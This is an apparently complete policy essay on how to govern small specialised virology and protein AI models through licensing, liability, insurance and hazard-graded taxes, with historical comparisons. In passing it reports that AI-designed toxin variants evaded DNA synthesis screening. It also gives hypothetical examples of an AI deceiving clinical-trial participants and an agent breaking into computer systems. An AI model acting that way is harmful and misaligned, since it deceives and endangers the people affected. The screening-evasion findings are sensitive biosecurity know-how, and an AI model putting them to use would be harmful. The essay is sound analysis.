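The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous, though most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from Representative Sara Jacobs' office, describes the bill as a set of requirements for "frontier" AI. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service.

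| Control | What it is aimed at | Would it cover a specialised model of 10^22 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Leading models, voluntarily | Very unlikely |
| Export controls | Technology that the Commerce Department chooses to control | Possibly, before publication |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | General-purpose models above 10^26 FLOP | No |
| MONITOR Act | "Advanced" models | Only if "advanced" includes narrow models with dangerous abilities |
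| SAFE AI Act | "Frontier" models | Only if "frontier" includes narrow models with dangerous abilities |

Compared with a compute tax, most of the American proposals replace the price with a limit but keep aiming at the largest developers.

### Finding small developers and stopping copies

A law that did cover small specialised models would be hard to enforce. The training run in the earlier example takes about 7,000 chip-hours, which one eight-chip server could finish in about 36 days. Such a server fits in a cupboard, and its electricity use would not stand out in a university building. A cloud company renting out the chips would know who was paying but might not know whether the customer was modelling viruses or industrial enzymes. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that enforcement generally gets harder as the AI industry becomes less centralised.

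But most of these developers work openly. Academic groups publish papers about their models and usually want others to use them, so a regulator could find many of these groups by reading the journals. Funders could make a licence a condition of a grant, and hosting websites could check a public register before accepting a model. Since most of the tools in the Global Risk Index's top class are fully open source, a licensing requirement that only law-abiding developers obeyed could still reduce the supply of ready-made tools to people who cannot build their own. It would do little to stop a capable group that trained a model in secret.

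Copying is a more serious problem. When the army discovered its mistake with anthrax, officials could use shipping records to identify and contact each laboratory that had received the samples. A model with 6 billion parameters takes up about 12 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick, and anyone who downloads it can pass it on without leaving a record. Regulators therefore have to license open models before release.

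Requiring permission before publication raises a constitutional problem in the United States. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a case about export licences for encryption software, a federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Model weights are less like ordinary writing than source code, because people don't read them, but a university that wanted to publish a model would still have a serious argument that requiring a licence was unconstitutional.

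### Burdens on universities and the risk of capture

Universities build most of these models, so they would bear most of the cost of licensing. If an application cost $200,000 in staff time and delay (an invented figure), it would be a much heavier burden on a model that cost $17,000 to train than a tax that doubled the price of compute. At that rate, licensing all 1,131 tools that the Global Risk Index found would cost about $226 million, while licensing only the 13 in its top class would cost $2.6 million.

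High fixed costs also favour large companies, which can spread them over many products and employ people to deal with regulators. These companies may then lobby for rules that keep smaller rivals out, a form of regulatory capture. Dias and co-authors found no concentration of pathogen research in a few institutions, which is partly reassuring. However, biodefence money was plentiful in those years and probably helped small groups pay for compliance, and academic modellers might have no such help.

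Inspectors can also become too close to the laboratories or companies they inspect, as the GAO warned about the Select Agent Program. To prevent this, the House version of the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to be independent of the AI industry and disclose their funding. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous. This gives it a reason to be strict, but because catastrophes are rare, proof that a model was too dangerous might come far too late.

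### Licensing by capability

The usual reply to the objection about burdens is to license only models with specific dangerous abilities, whatever their size. Every developer in the field might fill in a short questionnaire, and only those whose answers raised concern would face a full test. If the questionnaire cost $2,000 for each of the 1,131 tools and 13 of them needed a $200,000 application, the total would be about $5 million, compared with $226 million if every tool needed an application.

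This requires agreement on which abilities matter. Chan and colleagues observe that developers and policymakers have not set clear, consistently applied boundaries around the most dangerous ones. They recommend focusing on abilities linked to large-scale harm rather than treating all models that generate biological sequences as equally worrying.

A capability test also has to cover what a model can do with other software. Chan and colleagues note that a language model connected to specialist tools can provide help that the model alone would refuse to give. Licensing only the tool or only the language model might miss this.

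### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Another reply is to control a later, physical step. A digital design for a virus is harmless until someone makes it, and most researchers buy the DNA they need from specialist companies. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis a critical control point between design and physical reality. A company that screens orders compares each one with a database of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. If an order raises concern, staff ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose and can refuse the order.

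Screening works the same way whether a design came from a large general model, a small specialised one or no AI at all. The regulator does not need to find the developer or recall copies of the model. There are also far fewer synthesis companies than people who can download a model.

Screening has gaps. In a 2024 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. AI adds another difficulty, because many systems look for sequences similar to known threats, and a model may design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, entirely on computers. Existing screening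 software missed many of them. After the suppliers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work.

That is a large improvement from a software update, but the contest between screening and evasion will continue. Chan and colleagues report that in ABC-Bench, a set of biosecurity tests, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading synthesis screening. They also note that more laboratories now have benchtop machines that make DNA on site, so there may be no outside company to screen the order.

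American law requires less screening of gene synthesis orders than the technology allows. Government guidance has asked companies to screen since 2010, and members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, do so voluntarily. The Select Agent Program covers some genetic material that could itself produce a listed virus, but it does not create a general duty to screen. In 2024 the White House published a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement.

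At the start of 2026, no American statute required synthesis companies in general to screen their orders. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced early in the year, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. Britain's 2024 screening guidance is voluntary, while the European Union's draft Biotech Act would make customer checks compulsory. Until most countries that sell synthetic DNA make screening compulsory, companies that screen carefully will lose some business to those that don't, and an attacker refused by one company can try another.

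## Liability and insurance when the developer cannot pay

Licensing requires officials to decide in advance which models are dangerous, whereas liability leaves that question to the courts after someone has been harmed. Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

### When courts do better than regulators

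Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave the standard account of when to rely on liability and when to regulate in advance in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983). He compares the two on four points: whether private parties or the authorities know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for it, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For a small laboratory that publishes a virology model, these points do not all favour the same approach.

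Liability works well when people understand their own activity better than any official could, because they can then choose the cheapest precautions. The laboratory knows its data, its code and which safeguards would ruin the model for vaccine research, but it probably knows much less about who might misuse the model. A government has intelligence reports and can compare tools from many laboratories, so neither side has a clear advantage overall.

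A bigger weakness of liability is that the developer may escape a lawsuit. Someone would have to find the attacker, prove that he used the developer's model, and show that it made a difference. A virus's genome does not record which software helped design it, and someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer leaves no log with the developer. The FBI took almost seven years to name the man it held responsible for the anthrax letters.

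Even with proof, a developer may not be liable, because the harm also depended on the attacker's crime. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a conclusion on this from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how existing law applies to new technology. The taskforce concluded that a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer could have prevented the misuse and should have done so. It added that the more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. On this reading, developers of specialised models are more exposed to liability than developers of chatbots, although they would pay far less under a compute tax. But a laboratory that has published its weights can no longer prevent misuse, so a claim based on what happened after release would have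 to rest mainly on showing that the model was obviously dangerous.

Liability's main advantage is its low administrative cost. A licensing agency costs money every year and requires paperwork even from harmless projects. Courts act only when someone sues, and most of the 1,131 tools in the Global Risk Index will probably never hurt anyone.

The developer's inability to pay outweighs this saving. Shavell concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints, and a pandemic is an extreme example of such a hazard. He also thought regulation was insufficient on its own. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984), a companion paper, describes regulators who make mistakes because they know too little about the risk, and liability that is too weak because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. Using both is generally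 better. A regulator can set a minimum standard, and the threat of damages can push developers to exceed it when they know of further dangers. But a small laboratory could not pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of damages would add little, and safety would depend almost entirely on the minimum standard.

### What $20 million can and cannot deter

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone who has $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. Owing $100,000 is no worse for that person than owing $30,000, because either debt takes everything. The expected penalty is therefore smaller than the expected harm, so the person does too much of the risky activity and takes too little care doing it.

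Suppose a developer has $20 million, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and releasing the model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of one. Then:

expected harm = $10 trillion / 100,000 = $100 million

expected payment = $20 million / 100,000 = $200

The developer will release the model if doing so is worth more than $200 to it. Suppose a $1 million precaution, such as keeping the weights on a secure server and vetting users, would halve the risk. The precaution would reduce society's expected losses by $50 million but the developer's by only $100. Under strict liability, only a developer with at least $200 billion to lose would find the precaution worth buying.

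A negligence rule gives developers a somewhat stronger incentive. If courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it is not liable, so the precaution saves the developer its whole expected payment rather than half of it. Shavell proves that, for this reason, negligence can produce proper care from people whose assets are less than the harm they might do. In this example, the negligence rule lowers the assets required for proper care from $200 billion to $100 billion.

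| Developer's assets | Expected payment without the precaution | Value of the precaution to the developer, strict liability | Value of the precaution to the developer, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $200 | $100 | $200 |
| $50 billion | $500,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |
| $1 trillion | $10 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Enough to pay in full | $100 million | $50 million | $100 million |

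A drug company worth $50 billion would not spend the $1 million under either rule. The problem therefore affects large developers too, although it is much worse for small ones.

These figures are based on the assumption that developers care only about money, which is unfair to most scientists. The teams behind ESM3 and Evo 2 removed viral data although no court had threatened them. But if conscience and reputation already make developers careful, the threat of a lawsuit adds little.

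Larger awards would not help, because a developer that has already lost its $20 million cannot pay them. This is true even though economists usually recommend multiplying the damages when wrongdoers often escape suit, so that courts award ten times the harm if only one case in ten succeeds.

### Finding someone who can pay

One remedy Shavell considers is to make a richer party liable as well. A university, a funder or a website that hosts models has more to lose than the research group and has some control over what the group publishes. A university with $10 billion would still value the precaution at only $50,000 under strict liability. A hosting site might respond more strongly, since it would face the same risk from every hazardous model it carried and could refuse to host them.

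Extending liability may also fail to increase investment in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models what happens when companies build products on another firm's AI and that firm becomes liable for accidents. The added liability gives a direct reason to invest in safety, but it also lowers everyone's profits, which leaves less money to invest. Investment can therefore rise or fall. In one case the AI provider raises its access fees and spending on safety does not change. A site that hosts free models has no access fee to raise, so it would be more likely to delete biological models, including useful ones.

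A proposal in Lawfare would have leading AI companies jointly pay for catastrophic damage that one of them could not cover, much as insurers in a US state pay the policyholders of an insurer that fails. That would give each company a reason to watch the others. This might work for a few rich companies that understand one another's business, but it is hard to imagine hundreds of university groups in dozens of countries policing each other. If each of the 1,131 tools had a separate developer that could contribute $100,000, the fund would hold about $113 million against a loss of $10 trillion.

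The government could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before they start. Shavell objects that this shuts out people who would be willing to pay for the risk they create. He imagines a chemical plant that might cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million would exclude owners who could easily afford the $100,000. Shavell (2005) repeats the objection in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. For a virology model, no one could meet a minimum large enough to cover the harm, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

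Prison can deter people who have no money, and Shavell mentions it as a last resort. It is a fitting punishment for a developer who knowingly helps an attacker, but it is much harder to justify for a researcher who published a model in good faith and misjudged its risk.

A tax could cover whatever liability misses. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) finds that the government should use liability fully and add a tax only for harm that never leads to a suit. Liability comes first because it doesn't require anyone to estimate expected harm. If we extend this reasoning to developers who cannot pay, liability covers only $200 of the $100 million in expected harm in the $20 million example. The tax would have to cover the rest, and to set it the government would again have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

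### Weil's case for liability over a tax

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has argued most fully for controlling AI mainly through tort liability, the legal duty to compensate people one wrongfully harms. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares AI with climate change. Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount to the danger, so a government can tax it, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. By contrast, Weil thinks it is hard to say how much risk one decision by an AI developer adds, while any harm that results will often be traceable to a particular system and the people behind it.

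He has advanced general models in mind, and the case for liability over taxes is weaker for a virology model. He is right that such a model's marginal risk is hard to measure, so it may be hard to tax accurately. But it may also be hard to sue over. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can keep records of what each user asked, while the developer of a published biological model has no such records.

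Weil accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter a catastrophe, since the award would bankrupt the developer or the courts might no longer be working. He proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) after near-misses. For example, an AI system might run a clinical trial and deceive people into taking part. If the drug badly harms 100 of them, at $100,000 each, ordinary damages come to $10 million. If the court also finds that deploying a system this deceptive carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

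American courts would resist Weil's proposal for punitive damages. They usually award such damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil's award is also 200 times the ordinary damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change the malice or recklessness requirement, but admits that the constitutional limit is a serious barrier.

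The award also has to account for the chance that no near-miss happens or that the victims lose. If there is only a 10% chance that a near-miss happens and the victims win, a $2 billion award means the developer expects to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion to make up the difference.

Weil wrote his essay in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had given tort law a smaller role, mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation was in place. According to Weil, they doubted that tort law could handle very large harms, worried that strict liability would discourage innovation, and thought that courts might adapt too slowly. They also feared that some developers would misjudge the risk and go ahead anyway.

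Weil has strong replies to some of these points. A legislature could announce the rules before any case reached court. Strict liability, properly applied, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and if a project also benefits outsiders, the government can subsidise it directly. A regulator also has to guess at the size of the risk, and earlier than a jury, which has at least seen how one system failed. He adds that strict liability rewards developers for inventing new safety methods, while negligence requires only established ones.

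Van der Merwe and his co-authors have the stronger argument about very large harms when the developer is small, because near-miss damages still need a defendant who can pay them. If a developer has $20 million and the expected harm from its model is $100 million, it can lose at most $20 million, even if a near-miss is certain. Weil would require insurance that scales with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither get a policy it can afford nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. He fairly calls this a hybrid of liability and advance regulation, though for a small developer almost all the deterrence would come from the regulation.

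### Whether a virology model gives any warning

Weil's scheme depends on smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. He says it works badly if such accidents are unlikely, or if the measures that prevent small harms do little to prevent large ones, though he sees no strong reason to expect either. General models have already led to some lawsuits over smaller alleged harms. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven families sued leading developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide.

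Equivalents are harder to think of for a specialised biological model, which produces sequences or scores and does not converse with the public. The most informative near-miss would be a plot that the police stopped before anyone was hurt, but tort law compensates people for injuries, and a foiled plot may leave nobody with an injury to sue over. A laboratory worker might catch an infection from an organism the model had helped to design, which would give a court an injury to consider. But the infection might show only that the laboratory was careless, and be little guide to how useful the model would be to an attacker.

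Weil's approach is better suited to poisons and germs that do not spread between people. These can kill a few people without killing millions, as the anthrax letters did, so a model that helped with them might cause harm small enough for courts to handle. A pathogen that spreads easily is less likely to cause such limited harm, because attempts to make it may fail unnoticed in a laboratory until one succeeds.

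Suppose, generously, that near-misses are 100 times as likely as the catastrophe, or 1 in 1,000, and that each one leads to a successful suit. For expected damages to equal the $100 million of expected harm, a court would have to award $100 billion per near-miss. A company worth $50 billion could pay only half of that, but its expected payment would still rise from $500,000 to about $50 million. If the $1 million precaution also halved the chance of a near-miss, the company would buy it. For the developer with $20 million, the expected payment would rise from $200 to about $20,000, so the same precaution would be worth only about $10,000 and the developer still wouldn't buy it. Near-miss damages might therefore greatly improve the conduct of large companies but barely change that of the small laboratory.

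Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, find a similar limit to liability using a different model. They study partly autonomous products, such as self-driving cars, where mistakes by the AI or the human user can harm third parties. The AI may also pose an extreme risk, with potential harm so large that full liability is impractical. Developers choose how autonomous to make the product and how much to spend on safety.

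Courts in the model can still make the developer pay for ordinary accidents, and Chen and Hua find that damages should sometimes exceed the actual harm. Higher damages reduce excessive autonomy and can leave society better off even when they discourage some research. A well-designed liability rule leads the developer to choose the right amount of both autonomy and "balanced" research, which reduces the AI's risk in general. But no liability rule is fully efficient when research targets only the extreme risk. According to its abstract, the 2026 version in the *Economic Journal* adds that regulations limiting the extreme risk can do better in that case.

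An example with invented numbers suggests why. Suppose ordinary accidents cost $10 million a year, which the developer pays, and the extreme risk costs $30 million a year on average, which it would not pay. Research that halves both risks is worth $20 million a year to society but only $5 million to the developer. If courts charge four times the harm for ordinary accidents, that research becomes worth $20 million to the developer as well. Research that halves only the extreme risk is worth $15 million to society and nothing to the developer, whatever courts charge for ordinary accidents.

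Most precautions for a virology model are of this last kind. Withholding data on transmissibility or keeping the weights private does not prevent everyday accidents, because there are hardly any. The result comes from a model of products like cars, with paying customers and frequent minor crashes, so it applies only loosely to virology models. But liability works in that model of products because of ordinary accidents, which biology lacks, so the case for regulation is stronger for biology than for cars.

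### The nuclear precedent

Governments have dealt before with a small chance of a loss too large for a company to pay. In the 1950s, American companies would not build nuclear power stations without protection from lawsuits, and private insurers would cover only $60 million a plant. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which required operators to buy that cover, added $500 million of government cover, and capped liability at the total.

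Operators have since replaced the government's money with their own. Each power station must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country pays a share of the excess, up to about $158 million for each reactor. With around 95 reactors, this second layer comes to roughly $15 billion. Operators are not liable for losses beyond these two layers, and Congress would decide what to do about them.

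The shared layer gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. Insurers have never had to call on it. The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost them about $71 million in claims and legal expenses. But the cap is well below what the worst accidents can cost. Japan's government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima disaster cost more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion.

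*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) draws lessons from this history for AI, but deliberately covers only catastrophic losses that are still insurable. It notes that earlier research tends to recommend strict liability and to find that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than the operators of their systems, especially as the systems become more autonomous. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours strict, limited and exclusive developer liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. "Limited" means that liability is capped, and "exclusive" means that one party carries all of it, so insurers do not each have to cover the same accident for several firms.

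Weil objects to copying the Act, which van der Merwe and his co-authors had suggested as a possible model, because a cap on liability passes the worst losses to the public. Weil thinks this is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but he thinks nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants AI developers to bear the extreme losses because those most need preventing.

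His objection is weaker for a small developer, because bankruptcy already caps its liability at $20 million. A legal limit of $500 million would change nothing unless the law also required the developer to buy insurance up to that amount. At a 1 in 100,000 risk, fair insurance for $500 million would cost $5,000, which is 25 times the developer's expected liability payment without insurance and one twenty-thousandth of the expected harm.

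The Act's treatment of universities is a closer parallel. Several run small research reactors, and Congress exempted non-profit educational institutions from buying the insurance. The government covers their liability above $250,000, up to $500 million. This was reasonable because the reactors are small and separately licensed. If a law on AI made the same exemption, the institutions that build most biological models would not have to buy insurance, and a licence or some other rule would be needed to make them careful.

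### What insurers and legislators are offering

In late 2025, several large American insurers, including AIG and W. R. Berkley, asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some of their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Some specialist insurers began to sell policies for AI errors, but these cover ordinary business losses, in amounts that are tiny compared with the losses from a pandemic.

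Existing policies would not help much even without the new exclusions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* explains that a general liability policy might pay if an AI agent built into a physical product injured someone, and that a few cyber policies might cover a carelessly built agent, but it treats catastrophic risks separately. Many liability policies have also excluded communicable diseases since COVID-19, so a university that published a virology model may already have had no cover for a pandemic.

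AI Frontiers' essay accepts that traditional insurance cannot handle the extreme risks of the leading models and proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors in these bonds collect interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest rate they demand would provide a public estimate of the risk, which is useful because so few estimates exist. But the entire catastrophe bond market was worth only about $60 billion in 2025, and a bond for AI-assisted pandemics would have to define what triggers a payout. The World Bank's pandemic bonds did not require proof of what had caused the outbreak, and even so they paid out about $196 million for COVID-19 only in the spring of 2020, after the virus had spread around the world.

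Several proposals from 2026 would make developers easier to sue. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue them, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. According to the bill's findings, developers use contracts to shift liability onto businesses that cannot test the underlying models. The bill applies to "frontier" developers and models, so it probably would not cover a university's virology model, which most of the licensing bills also leave out.

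Hashim and colleagues report that the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule suits an AI agent that breaks into a computer system nobody told it to access, but it fits a virology model badly, even if such a model counts as "frontier". A model that correctly predicts which mutations help a virus spread is working as its developer intended, and the attacker who uses the prediction intends the harm.

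Ramakrishnan's later work, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, also focuses on systems that misbehave. Ramakrishnan prefers to develop negligence law, partly by borrowing a "malfunction doctrine" from the law on defective products. This doctrine lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed, without proof of exactly what went wrong. That would help someone injured by an erratic general model, but it is less suited to a dangerous biological model, which is more likely to do harm by working well.

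### How a compulsory premium resembles a tax

Suppose the law required developers to insure a virology model against all the harm it might cause before releasing it. A fair premium equals the probability of a claim multiplied by its size. For the model in the earlier example, that is 1 in 100,000 times $10 trillion, or $100 million, the same as the corrective tax on its release. The developer faces the same choice under either system, but with insurance, an insurer sets the rate and keeps the money as a reserve against claims. The developer owns only a fifth of the $100 million, so it cannot release the model. If another model added only a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophe, its premium would be $10,000, which a university could pay.

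An insurer has some advantages over a tax office. It loses money if it charges too little and loses customers if it charges too much, and it can send inspectors and offer discounts. Shavell shows that compulsory full cover leads to the right amount of care if insurers can see how careful a developer is and price accordingly. If they can't, an insured developer takes no care, because the insurer pays for everything. Some precautions for biological models are easy to check, such as removing viral sequences from the training data or keeping the weights on a server, but it is harder to see whether staff vet users properly. For small developers, the risk that insurance removes the incentive to be careful is minor, since without insurance they had only a $100 incentive.

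The resemblance to a corrective tax holds only if the policy covers the full loss:

| Cover the law requires | Fair premium | Share of expected harm it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $5,000 | 0.005% |
| $15 billion | $150,000 | 0.15% |
| $10 trillion | $100 million | 100% |

No insurer could pay a full claim on the policy in the last row, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, have less than $1 trillion of capital between them. An insurer with $50 billion that promised to pay $10 trillion would be judgment-proof too. It could lose only $50 billion, so it would break even with a premium of $500,000, and competition could push the price down towards that. Regulators would have to forbid insurers from making promises they could not keep. The government could insure the losses too large for private insurers and charge for it, but that charge would be a tax on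 release, and officials would again have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

Insurers would mostly refuse to provide full cover, and a developer they refused would in effect be denied a licence. Weil welcomes this because it lets a more cautious party stop a careless developer. But insurers avoid risks they cannot price, so they might turn down a fairly safe model because it was unfamiliar. They have no duty to consider what medicine would lose without the model, and a rejected university might have nobody to appeal to.

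Insurers can also charge too little. A developer needs only one insurer to cover it, so if ten estimate the risk independently, it will buy from the one with the lowest estimate. The premium will therefore tend to be too low even if the estimates are right on average. A licensing agency can also be wrong, but a developer cannot choose among ten agencies within one country.

The law would also have to define which models need a policy, as it would for a licence or a release tax.

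## Do taxes that differ by domain become regulation by category?

A tax whose rate depends on the field a model works in addresses the complaint that compute is the wrong tax base, much as the sector-specific taxes in Acemoglu and Lensman's model do. But it has to sort models into classes, just as a licence or compulsory insurance does. The objection is that such a tax may amount to licensing. If officials decide which models are most dangerous and tax them at a rate no developer will pay, they have banned a category of model.

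The sample schedule below taxes each release of a model, so developers cannot cut their bills just by training smaller models. The rates follow Pigou's rule for a $10 trillion catastrophe, and the probabilities are invented.

| Class of model | Added probability of a catastrophe | Tax on each release |
|---|---|---|
| Weather, materials and other fields with no known route to mass harm | None | None |
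| Proteins and genomes, except those of viruses that infect animals or people | 1 in 1 billion | $10,000 |
| Viruses that infect only animals | 1 in 10 million | $1 million |
| Traits such as transmissibility in viruses that infect people | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |

Three questions help to show whether a schedule like this still works as a tax:

- Does anyone still choose to pay?
- Does safer conduct within a class lower the bill?
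- Does assessing the tax need the same hazard classification as a licence?

### Applying the questions to the schedule

Whether any developer in the class pays the tax depends on how much release is worth to them. Suppose 50 developers plan to release models of human viruses. Release is worth $500,000 to 30 of them, $5 million to 15 and $200 million to the other five.

| Tax on each release | Groups that pay and release | Revenue |
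|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 20 | $20 million |
| $100 million | 5 | $500 million |
| $1 billion | 0 | None |

A $1 billion tax would stop all 50 groups, so it is effectively a ban. A $100 million tax would stop 45 of them, while the other five, probably companies, would pay it and go ahead. A licensing agency would have no reason to sort developers this way, because being willing to pay $100 million is not evidence that a developer's model is safe.

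The sample schedule taxes every model in a class at the same rate, so a developer can't lower its tax by acting more safely. In the liability example, a $1 million precaution halved a model's expected harm of $100 million. Taking that precaution would not change the developer's tax under this schedule, but would reduce it by $50 million if the tax equaled each model's own expected harm.

A government could add discounts for precautions. Faivre and Cen suggest lower bills for systems that do well on public safety benchmarks, but they warn that firms might pass the tests while doing little to reduce the underlying risk. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposes tax credits for safety research and for consumers who buy certified products, along with surcharges on AI that endangers the public. A credit against income tax would do little for a university that pays none. Officials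 would also have to check every precaution that earned a discount, and a long list of discounts would closely resemble the conditions of a licence.

The sample schedule needs three lines between classes and a rate for each class, while a licence needs only one line, between models that require permission and models that don't. Officials could save some work by sorting models by subject and training data instead of testing each one, but the rate would then reflect only the average risk in the class. Suppose a class contains ten models, nine with an expected harm of $1 million and one with an expected harm of $991 million. The average is $100 million, and a tax of that amount would keep the nine fairly safe models off the market while letting a rich developer release the dangerous one. Developers would also dispute their class, for instance by describing a model of immune escape as a tool for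 designing vaccines.

Timing also makes a release tax more like a licence. Tax offices usually collect after the taxed event, but nobody can recall a published model, so the government would have to require proof of payment before release. Officials would then have to classify the model before accepting the payment.

### An American tax graded by damage to the ozone layer

Some taxes have varied with hazard and still worked as prices. Since 1990 the United States has taxed chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which companies once used widely in refrigerators, foam, solvents and fire extinguishers. The U.S. Code's *26 USC 4681* sets the amount:

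tax per pound = base rate × ozone-depletion factor

The factor is a chemical's damage to the ozone layer relative to that of CFC-11, a refrigerant with a factor of 1. The base rate began at $1.37 a pound and reached $5.35 in 1995, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *The United States Experience with Economic Incentives for Protecting the Environment* (2001). That year the tax on methyl chloroform, a solvent with a factor of 0.1, was about 53 cents a pound. The tax on Halon-1301, a fire-extinguishing gas with a factor of 10, was $53.50. The base rate has risen 45 cents a year since then, so in 2026 the tax is $19.30 a pound for CFC-11 and $193 for Halon-1301, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Form 6627* (2026).

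Many companies chose to pay the tax. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance (ILSR), a non-profit, reports that the first rate was about twice the price of the chemicals, yet the tax raised $2.9 billion in its first five years. Companies paid less if they switched to a safer chemical with a lower factor, and they paid no tax on milder substitutes called HCFCs.

EPA reports that consumption, weighted by the depletion factors, fell from 318,000 tonnes in 1989 to 200,000 in 1990, the tax's first year. Hoerner, who studied the tax, credits it with cutting production well beyond what the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on these chemicals, required. EPA also thinks the tax contributed significantly, but finds its effect hard to isolate because the government was also running a trading system for production allowances, promoting recycling and telling companies that a phase-out was coming.

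Under those limits, the United States froze production of the most harmful group of chemicals at 1986 levels, cut it by 75% by 1994 and, with limited exceptions, ended it by 1996 (Pasfield and Paeffgen, 2013, *How to Enforce a Carbon Tax*). The tax encouraged companies to switch sooner and discouraged them from using up old stocks, but the limits guaranteed that production would end. The government did not rely on price alone, even though it had a good scientific scale and people paid the tax.

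Politics also affected the rates. Boroshok's *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* lists a 1993 rate of about 25 cents a pound for Halon-1301, although the formula would have given $33.50. The rate was also about 25 cents for chemicals used in rigid foam insulation, and $1.67 for those used in medical inhalers. An AI tax might include similar exceptions for vaccine research, and officials would then have to decide which virology models qualified.

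A tax that rises every year gives buyers a reason to stockpile. Congress countered this with an inventory tax on the stocks that dealers and manufacturers held each January 1. In 1993 the rate on new CFC-11 rose from $1.67 to $3.35, and the inventory tax was the difference, $1.68, so nobody could save money by buying early. Boroshok counts 1,032 businesses that reported the inventory tax that year, totaling about $48 million.

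Smuggling was harder to stop. Developing countries could keep producing the chemicals for ten more years, and both the phase-out and the tax made illegal imports profitable. Pasfield and Paeffgen report that in the mid-1990s these chemicals were second only to cocaine among goods smuggled through the port of Miami. EPA knew which companies held production and import allowances, and the customs service knew which companies were importing, but at first the two agencies didn't compare their records.

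Both problems would be worse for AI models. Developers could rush to publish before a release tax took effect, and the government could not tax existing copies afterwards because it would not know who had them. Smuggling would also be easier, since anyone can send a model abroad in minutes, while moving tonnes of refrigerant takes ships and warehouses. A smuggled model could also be used repeatedly, whereas refrigerant is gone once a customer has used it.

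### Denmark's pesticide tax

Denmark has graded its pesticide tax by hazard since July 2013. Before that, the tax was a percentage of the price. According to the Nordic Council of Ministers, critics objected that newer, less hazardous pesticides tended to cost more, so farmers paid more tax on them than on older, more dangerous ones. A flat compute tax has a similar flaw because it falls most heavily on some of the most careful developers.

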